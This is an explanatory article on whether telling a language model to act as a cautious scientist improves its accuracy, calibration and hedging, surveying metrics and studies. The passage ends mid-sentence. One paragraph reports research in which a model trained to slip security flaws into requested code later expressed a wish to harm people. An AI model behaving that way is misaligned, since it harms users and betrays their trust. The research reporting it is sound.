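# Asking a language model to play an uncertain scientist: effects on accuracy, calibration and tone

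## What the prompt asks for and how its effect is measured

The prompt tells a language model to answer as a careful researcher would, weighing several possibilities and stating how sure it is. Users hope this will improve the model's reasoning, or at least make its stated confidence match how often it is right, but the prompt may change only the tone. Models tend to overstate how often they are right. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) found that the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave for its answers to medical questions were 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

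The prompt below is an example of this kind. Published experiments have tested parts of it and similar prompts, but not this exact wording.

> You are a cautious scientist. Do not sound more certain than the evidence allows, and express doubt where you have it. Before you answer, list three possible answers and give a probability to each of them and to "something else", so that the four add up to 100%. Name one finding that would change your mind. Then give your final answer and the probability that it is correct.

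As an invented example, suppose someone asks a model which metal has the highest melting point. Without the prompt, the model might reply "Tungsten." With it, the model might give tungsten a 90% probability, rhenium 6%, osmium 2% and something else 2%, add that a corrected measurement for rhenium could change the ranking, and conclude that the answer is probably tungsten, with 90% confidence. Both replies are correct, so the prompt did not improve accuracy here. Checking whether 90% was the right figure requires scoring many answers.

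### Role, manner and procedure

The illustrative prompt has three parts, which experimenters can vary separately. The opening sentence is a role prompt, or persona prompt, which tells the model who to be. The sentence about doubt is a manner instruction, which concerns tone and attitude. The rest is a procedure instruction, a list of steps to carry out.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, isolated the role almost completely by putting either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" in front of otherwise identical instructions. They also tested procedures with no role attached. One made the model list its best few guesses with a probability for each, much as the illustrative prompt does. Another presented the question and a proposed answer in a fresh session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A third had the model break its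 reasoning into steps and state its confidence in each, then multiplied those confidences. Multiplying can lower the overall confidence even when the model has no particular reason to doubt the conclusion. For example, five steps at 90% each give 59%.

The procedure and the role may also affect answers in different ways. A procedure makes the model write more text before it answers, and because each word depends on the words before it, this may change the answer. A role doesn't add this intermediate text, so if it improves answers, it must do so less visibly, for instance by steering the model towards the kind of text that careful people write.

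Many practical prompts combine these parts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels of simulated experts to estimate risks. Each panelist received a persona and also had to give a point estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. A good result from such a prompt doesn't show that the persona helped unless someone also runs the same procedure without it or with a different persona.

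### Four outcomes and their measures

When a model answers the same few hundred questions with and without the prompt, its responses may differ in accuracy, calibration, discrimination and wording. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is the extent to which correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Wording can change while the answers and stated confidence stay the same, as when the model uses more hedges, which are words or phrases such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken a claim. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats hedging as a signal separate from stated probabilities and points out that a model that hedges on every response gives readers no useful information.

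Stated confidence is the probability, or the phrase of certainty, that the model gives for its own answer. It is easy to collect but sensitive to how the request is worded and what form of reply it asks for. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) elicited it from five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. If the formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean full agreement. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or above, but in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when it had the option, although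 under that scoring passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Larger models may be more consistent, but an experiment that compares a cautious role with a neutral prompt should still use exactly the same wording to ask for confidence in both.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

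ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is given here as a fraction, and 0 is best. The result can depend on how answers are grouped by confidence, often into ten bands of equal width. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, one confidence signal, a classifier that read the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bands and 0.034 with ten, on the same 842 questions. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

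The Brier score needs no groups. Write p for the stated probability that an answer is right, and y for the outcome, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always stating 50% gives exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the term (p − q)² depends on what the model states, and it is zero when p equals q. Squaring the error therefore ensures that overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one.

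For discrimination, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Despite the name, it has a simple reading as a count of pairs:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this reading to radiologists. One reader had rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal; 51 came from patients with disease and 58 from patients without. Pairing each scan from the first group with each from the second gives 2,958 pairs. A pair scored 1 if the diseased patient's scan had the more suspicious rating and a half if the ratings tied. The total was 2,642 points, an area of 0.893. The same calculation works for a model's answers,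 with right answers in place of diseased patients and confidence in place of suspicion. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so raising or lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

Intrinsic confidence is how sure a model is by some measure other than its own statement. The common method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the replies agree. Xiong and colleagues define it, for a given answer, as

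intrinsic confidence = repeated samples that give the same answer ÷ all repeated samples

If eight of ten samples name tungsten, the intrinsic confidence in tungsten is 0.8. Agreement among samples does not prove that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. But it gives a baseline for stated confidence. If a cautious role lowers stated confidence from 90% to 60% and the samples agree as often as before, the role has changed only how the model reports its confidence.

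### One hundred questions, scored three ways

Suppose a model given a plain prompt answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 90% confidence every time. Every answer falls in the same confidence group, so the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

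Now a cautious role makes the same model state 60% every time, without changing its answers. The ECE drops to 0, which is a perfect score, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model still states the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

If the model instead states 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right, the ECE is again 0, but the Brier score is 0.15. Of the 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,575 and equal confidence in 750. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.81.

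In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate what has improved in each case. His decomposition, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, restates and derives more simply, splits the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy of the answers given at that confidence. Despite its name, a higher value is worse. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when accuracy varies more between levels. Both averages weight each level by its number of answers. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

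| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Moving from a constant 90% to a constant 60% cuts the Brier score by 0.09, and moving from there to two levels of confidence cuts it by another 0.09. The first change improves reliability and the second improves resolution, but the total score alone does not distinguish them. Siegert shows that reliability is exactly the amount by which recalibration could lower the score, that is, by replacing each stated value with the accuracy observed at that value. Anyone with a record of past answers can do this without changing the model. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to verifying weather forecasts that such statistical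 correction cannot improve resolution.

### Calibration without discrimination

Lowering every number can therefore perfect a model's calibration while leaving it no better at marking which of its answers are wrong. Weather forecasters have long known this; *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a widely used image classifier that was right on 85% of test images and replaced all its confidence values with its average accuracy on a separate set of images. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than three standard recalibration methods achieved, and accuracy did not change. But the Brier score, calculated over all the image classes, rose from 0.227 to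 0.275, because using a single constant discarded information in the original probabilities.

Language models can end up doing something similar without anyone imposing a constant. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a reward that penalised the squared gap between confidence and correctness. Training lowered the ECE but did not raise the AUROC. The model had shifted its replies among a few dominant confidence values, enough to get the average right. Since direct training on a proper scoring rule can have this result, so can a prompt to act as a cautious scientist.

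ECE alone can also favor the less informative signal when a study compares stated with intrinsic confidence. Ghosh and colleagues had every signal for 842 questions, and their small models answered about 28% of them correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 after calibration, against 0.068 for agreement among repeated samples. But stated confidence stayed close to the overall success rate, and its resolution was 0.032, against 0.064 for sample agreement. Sample agreement also had the lower Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

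A high AUROC also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is checking its own work. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation with 100,000 questions in which an estimator used only the difficulty of each question, not the answer, and still reached an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.83. The model in the worked example could likewise reach its AUROC of 0.81 by stating 30% whenever a question looks obscure. That is useful, but a model that checked its work would give different confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

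The drop from 90% to 60% is still very useful to someone who needs an accurate average. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses three, so that acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A user who trusts the constant 90% acts on all 100 answers and loses 60 units, while one who trusts the constant 60% acts on none and loses nothing. But a constant gives the user no way to pick out the better answers. With the two-level model, the user acts on the 50 answers at 90%, gets 45 right, and gains 30 units. This is an example of selective prediction, in which a model answers, or a user acts, only when confidence is above some threshold, and researchers measure how far the error rate falls. Here it falls from 40% to 10%.

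Lowering a model's stated confidence does not always improve its calibration. If a cautious role lowered the two-level model's stated confidence by 20 percentage points, to 70% and 10%, the AUROC would stay at 0.81, but the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.20 and the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.19. Some models are already underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, but stated less confidence than its accuracy warranted on all four types of question, so lowering its confidence on every question would have made its calibration worse.

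Changes in accuracy complicate all of these comparisons. Xiong and colleagues describe GPT-4 working step by step through school arithmetic problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence on every one, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A procedure that raises accuracy can therefore improve calibration without changing the stated confidence. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, through its uncertainty term. In weather forecasting this term depends on the weather, which the forecaster cannot alter. When a model rates its own answers, the term depends on how many it gets right, and it is largest at 50%. A prompt that cut accuracy from 60% to 20%, with confidence falling to match, would improve the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16. A claim that a role has improved a model's confidence therefore means little without the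 accuracy under each prompt.

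## GPT-3 and the first prompts for uncertainty, 2020 to 2023

Prompts that invite a language model to express doubt go back to the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave a limited group of users access to GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict how a text continues, so users who wanted answers had to write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with them. The software engineer Kevin Lacker did so in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, using OpenAI's suggested opening of five ordinary questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on trivia, but it answered absurd questions in the same even tone. It wrote that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit, and it named Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600.

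Lacker noted that his opening contained no nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behavior drastically. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with a prompt that described a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, then gave two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 began to give that reply to nonsense. Cammarata explained that the model is "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do", not trying to be right.

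### Sabeti's test of "yo be real"

Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He expanded the prompt to thirteen example questions, five of them nonsense, and set GPT-3 to always give its most probable continuation. He then asked it 36 sensible questions and 15 nonsense ones, and counted how often it identified each kind correctly.

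| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | How many Pizza Huts are there in California? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | Can a human swallow an elephant whole? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What's Larry Page's Gmail password? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How many kidneys does a pencil have? | 14 of 15 |

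These counts measure how well GPT-3 sorted sensible questions from nonsense, not whether its answers were correct. GPT-3 treated all six questions about physical impossibilities as sensible and got four of them wrong, agreeing for instance that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox. The prompt also gave it no way to say that it did not know, so it could only answer the unknowable questions or call them nonsense. It called the question about the password nonsense and predicted that the Yankees would win the World Series in 2055.

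The examples in the prompt also affected GPT-3's answers a great deal. When Sabeti first asked how a computer hard drive works, GPT-3 replied "yo be real". He noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer. The table counts this second answer. He also wrote eight sensible questions that kept much of the wording of some nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because a nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. The totals exclude these six failures.

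Even when the prompt worked, the margin could be small. When Sabeti used Cammarata's original prompt to ask about bonks and quoits, GPT-3 gave "yo" a 36% probability as the first word. The next most likely word, at 17.5%, was "A", which led to the sentence "A quoit has two bonks."

Cammarata's opening contained a role, a rule about what to say, and worked examples, and Sabeti kept all three. His results show that a prompt could make GPT-3 reject nonsense, but they don't show that the description of a brilliant AI helped.

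### The argument from imitation

Cammarata's remark nevertheless suggests a general reason to expect something from roles. Reynolds and McDonell made the idea explicit in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), where they wrote that anticipating GPT-3's reaction to a prompt involves "modelling virtual human writer(s)". Applied to a cautious scientist, the argument needs four premises:

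1. A language model continues a text as the speaker described in it would.
2. In the training text, careful speakers are right more often than others, or at least express doubt where they are more likely to be wrong.
3. A prompt such as "You are a cautious scientist" selects speakers who are careful, and not merely speakers who sound careful.
4. The model can supply what such a speaker would know.

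If all four conditions hold, the role should improve accuracy, or raise confidence on right answers relative to wrong ones. If the prompt changes only the style, the only effect will be more hedging. The role also can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, gave some of the best evidence for the argument. They proposed that truthful sources, such as health agencies and established newspapers, share features, perhaps a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can learn to recognize these shared features, which they call a truthful persona, and use them to tell truth from falsehood even though nobody has labeled the training text.

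To test this, they further trained Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on true answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On 164 questions held back from training, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. The questions had no facts in common, so Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training ones. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain either, because the same amount of training on ordinary trivia made Alpaca less truthful.

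Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Most of this evidence also comes from training, which changes the model, whereas a role prompt only adds text. In the experiment closest to prompting, Joshi and colleagues put solved examples before the question. Twenty examples raised truthfulness substantially and ten did not, but a list of true answers gives a model much more information than a sentence naming a role.

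They then trained small models from scratch on equations written by invented agents, whose truthfulness they controlled. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so combining 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 and incorrectly give 1. In one version of the training data, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others almost never did. In another, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Only models trained on the first version learned to extend an agent's truthfulness to an operator they had never seen that agent use. This supports the idea that a model that imitates truthful speakers can be truthful on new topics, provided that truthful speakers resemble one another across topics.

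Joshi and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read the small model's internal activations just before it replied. The classifiers recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever agent the model was imitating. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation, which served as a control, less than 50% of the time. The model had apparently computed both answers and then given the one that suited the agent. If large models work this way, a careful role could help when a model has learned both a fact and a popular misconception about it, but it couldn't supply a fact that the model never learned. The small model also had an easier task, because a dedicated symbol identified every agent, while a large model has to infer who is speaking from the words.

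### Assistants as selected characters

Unlike GPT-3, current assistants receive further training after the text prediction stage to behave as a particular helpful character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that these assistants should still be understood as imitating characters. On this account, a model learns a repertoire of characters by predicting text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, that users talk to.

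One piece of evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code that users had requested for ordinary purposes. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each training example implies about the character. Inserting flaws unasked suggests malice, while supplying them on request suggests obedience. They also cite researchers who located a "propensity to hallucinate" in models' internal activations and found that system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can strengthen or weaken it. That is encouraging for role prompts, although it leaves open whether a role changes what a model represents as true.

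The same account implies that a role cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author. If an author believes that water boils at 50°C, a character may say so, and making that character a cautious scientist would not correct the figure. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains. If they are broadly right, a user who types "You are a cautious scientist" today is addressing a character that training has already shaped, including how it expresses doubt. GPT-3 in 2020 had no such default character, which is one reason its results may not apply to current assistants.

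### Nonsense or merely unusual?

According to the argument, a model imitating a careful speaker will express doubt in the right places. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) tested whether GPT-3 did. By then a LessWrong user called rictic had proposed a shorter prompt, which Simon Willison quoted in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. It no longer mentioned a brilliant AI and just told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had really happened. According to rictic this often worked, so GPT-3 could recognize at least some nonsense without the role.

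Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He also found the reply "yo be real" ambiguous, since people might say it to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt therefore allowed three responses and gave an example of each. GPT-3 could answer the question, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it couldn't answer, or say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense.

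He then asked about two dozen questions, most of them meaningful but odd. GPT-3 treated three meaningful ones as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave definite answers to seven questions and got five right. Its two wrong answers were that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 7, 2024, a day before the real one, and that the Gettysburg Address does not quote the Declaration of Independence.

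GPT-3 also handled some questions well. It said it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and replied "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. Davis concluded that it told the three kinds of question apart better than chance but not reliably, and he stressed that the sample was very small. Because he deliberately chose odd questions, his counts show that GPT-3 could express doubt about the wrong questions, but they don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

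Davis also asked GPT-3 some of the questions using rictic's exact wording, which doesn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" to the same questions as before, but it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know", which a careful person would say without being given the phrase.

### Humble phrases in Classical Chinese

A model could learn to express doubt in the wrong places if the people who wrote its training text used phrases of doubt for purposes other than admitting ignorance. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Classical Chinese, with no later training as an assistant. They sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These phrases appeared in 8.3% of cases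 on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, such as questions about modern concepts. If the model had been expressing its own ignorance, they would have been more common on the unfamiliar questions.

Chen and colleagues trace the pattern to court etiquette. In the histories, officials often open with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model learned to reproduce the formula when a question resembled those in its training text. Unfamiliar questions matched no such scene, so the model invented an answer without the formula.

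The authors call this result suggestive. The p-value of 0.023 comes from seven snapshots of one training run, which are not independent samples, and counting key phrases is a crude way to detect doubt. The difference also did not appear in other languages. Four English GPT-2 models used such phrases about equally often on known and unknown topics, and three Japanese models almost never used them. Still, none of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt on unknown topics than on known ones.

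The Chinese model did process true and false history differently. Chen and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. It averaged 31 on 92 prompts about real events and 75 on 92 prompts about invented ones. They interpreted this gap as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. Some of the gap may reflect familiar wording instead. The phrase for Huo Qubing's march from Longxi, a real event, occurs 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never occurs. Davis suspected a similar confusion in GPT-3 between false statements and merely unusual ones.

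Training can connect such internal signals to words. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to give a confidence level with each answer. The levels were well calibrated, and remained moderately calibrated on questions unlike those in training. They concluded that the model was responding to uncertainty about its own answers "rather than imitating human examples". A role prompt relies on imitation, so their result is not evidence that a role prompt would also connect internal signals to words.

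### Hedges inserted into trivia questions

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, measured how cautious wording affects accuracy. They wrote the first words of the answer for GPT-3 rather than assigning it a role or asking it to be careful. The model then had to complete "What is the capital of France? I think it's..." or "I'm certain it's...". They tested fifty such openings on four sets of questions, three with 200 questions each and one with 53 about capital cities.

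Accuracy averaged 47% after openings that expressed doubt and 40% after openings that expressed certainty. On questions about capital cities, accuracy fell to 14% with "We realize it's" but reached 100% with many other openings. Verbs that take the truth of a statement for granted, such as "know" and "realize", accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

GPT-3 was more accurate with expressions of doubt than with expressions of certainty, but this doesn't show that caution helps, because it often did better with no added phrase. The table gives its accuracy with the question alone and with the best-performing expressions of doubt.

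| Question set | Question alone | Best hedge that cites a source | Best hedge without a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 62.5% | 66.0% ("Online says it's") | 55.5% ("I would need to double check but maybe it's") |
| Capital cities | 100% | 100% (several) | 100% (several) |
| Jeopardy | 45.0% | 37.0% ("The internet says it's") | 37.0% ("It could be") |
| Natural Questions | 27.5% | 34.0% ("Wikipedia claims it's") | 27.5% ("Presumably it's") |

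No hedge that lacked a source beat the plain question on any of the four question sets, even though picking the best of many phrases after the fact favors the hedges. The gains came from phrases that cite Wikipedia or the internet. Zhou and colleagues classed these as expressions of doubt because "Wikipedia claims" doesn't commit the speaker to the claim. "I would need to double check" is closer to what an uncertain scientist would say, and it lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by seven percentage points.

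Zhou and colleagues also inserted percentages into prompts, as in "I'm 90% sure it's...". A well-calibrated speaker who said this would be right about 90% of the time, but GPT-3 was right on only 57% of TriviaQA questions. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, although here it compares accuracy with a number the researchers chose rather than one the model stated. Accuracy usually peaked when the inserted percentage was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%.

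To explain why certainty hurt, Zhou and colleagues examined the question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Expressions of doubt appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions, while expressions of certainty appeared 104 times in answers and 280 times in questions. People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people answering write "I think this should work", often to be polite. A hedge might therefore steer GPT-3 towards text by people who know the answer, without making it more careful.

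Their counts support the explanation better for hedges than for expressions of certainty. The phrase "I know" accounts for the entire difference in expressions of certainty. The others occur about 35 times per million words in both questions and answers, and "It must be" is more common in answers. The pattern for hedges remains without "I think", the most frequent one. But no one retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away, so the link to the training data remains a plausible guess.

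The internal probabilities don't suggest better knowledge either. On three of the four question sets, when GPT-3 answered correctly, it gave the right answer slightly less probability after a hedge than after an expression of certainty. On all four, it spread probability more evenly over the alternatives after a hedge. The hedge made the model's predictions less decisive, as the wording would suggest, but this doesn't show that it made the model less confident specifically on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

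In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3 when it could hedge some answers and not others. They showed it about fifty solved examples in which the answers it had given a low probability were hedged, then asked it 100 trivia questions. It got 74% right when it hedged and 83% when it didn't, so the hedges gave some information about accuracy. When the examples taught it to add expressions of certainty instead, it was right about 80% of the time with or without them. Accuracy was 63% when the phrase came before the answer and 80% when it came after, which is a reason not to make a model sound cautious before it answers.

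Models answered more accurately after a hedge than after an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain", but the gap was already shrinking with newer models. It was 7.6 percentage points for the version of GPT-3 in the main experiments and 2.9 for GPT-4, which got 82.2% right after a hedge and 79.3% after an emphatic phrase.

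## Stated confidence under cautious, confident, expert and lay roles

In the GPT-3 experiments, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto chose the hedges and percentages themselves and measured how the answers changed. Chat models can state their own confidence, so researchers can also give a model a role and measure whether its stated confidence changes. The results of two such experiments seem to conflict. In one, ChatGPT's calibration was almost the same whether the prompt called it cautious or confident. In the other, three later models gave high estimates of their scores in expert roles and low estimates in lay roles, although they answered about equally well in both.

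### Confidence without a role

Most models overstate their confidence even without an assigned role. Xiong and colleagues asked five models to answer eight sets of questions and state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4, the best of the five, to 0.52 for GPT-3, the worst. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

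Later models can be just as overconfident on hard questions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, which covers eleven models including GPT-4o, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence averaged 0.15 on a set of science questions and 0.61 on PopQA, a set with many obscure facts. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports overconfidence in reasoning models too, but it measures the probability a model assigns to its output, not the confidence it states. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which is underconfident on multiple-choice questions.

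When a model isn't asked to state its confidence, the wording of its answer is also a weak indicator of whether the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

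Part of the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after this training. It measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the ECE by 0.13, and putting the questions in a chat format added another 0.03. A prompt meant to make an assistant cautious therefore has to counteract overconfidence that its training increased.

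### A confident GPT and a cautious GPT

Xiong and colleagues tested the role alone on the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompt began with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then asked the model to reason step by step and give an answer and its confidence. The ECE was 0.274 in the confident role and 0.281 in the cautious role, and the AUROC was 0.568 in the confident role and 0.595 in the cautious role. Accuracy was 71% in the confident role, and they found no significant change in the cautious role.

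The ECE was slightly higher in the cautious role than in the confident role, though simply lowering every stated confidence should have reduced it. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which in the confident role is 71.0% + 27.4%, or about 98%. The AUROC rose slightly in the cautious role, as it should if the model was being more careful, but this is a single comparison on one model with no margin of error, so the rise could easily be chance.

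The effect may be small partly because stated confidence reacts weakly to almost everything, so one adjective in the prompt is unlikely to change it much. *Calibration Is Not Enough* rephrased the instruction in ten ways and compared the confidence that models gave to equivalent answers. It varied by a standard deviation of only one or two percentage points, which is desirable because the rephrasings did not change the meaning. But confidence also changed little when the answer changed. On the science questions, it differed only about three points more between different answers to the same question than between equivalent answers. On PopQA, the additional difference was about seven points.

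A blunter instruction does change stated confidence. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". With the plain prompt, the model had given nearly every answer to a set of object-counting questions 100% confidence, and only half of those answers were right. With the added instruction, about 90% of the answers at 100% confidence were right, as were about 10% of those at 10% confidence. The ECE fell by 16% and the AUROC rose by 29%. Lowering all the confidence scores equally could not have raised the AUROC, so the instruction must also have spread them out, and their clustering at 100% had left a lot of room for this.

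This is one example on one question set, and the prompt dictates the numbers instead of leaving the model to work out what a cautious person would say. A milder version, which *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces, only tells the model that it is making important decisions and should avoid "giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The main results in *SteerConf* don't show how well either instruction works alone, because they combine five prompts that range from very cautious to very confident:

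combined confidence = average stated confidence × share of prompts that give the most common answer × consistency of the stated confidences

The last two factors can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence is never higher than the average. This alone tends to reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. The combination also improved discrimination. For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.81. The improvement presumably comes from comparing the five replies, since a model that changes its answer or its confidence under pressure is more likely to be wrong. A user who adds one cautious instruction doesn't have several replies to compare.

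### Experts, laymen and randomly chosen people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested roles that imply different amounts of knowledge. They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU. The hardest came from GPQA, whose questions were written by people who have or are working towards a PhD. The models answered ten questions at a time as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, the models estimated how many of the ten a person in that role would get right, without answering the questions themselves.

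To compare these estimates with the model's estimate of its own score, Xu and colleagues adapted a measure from the psychology of overconfidence:
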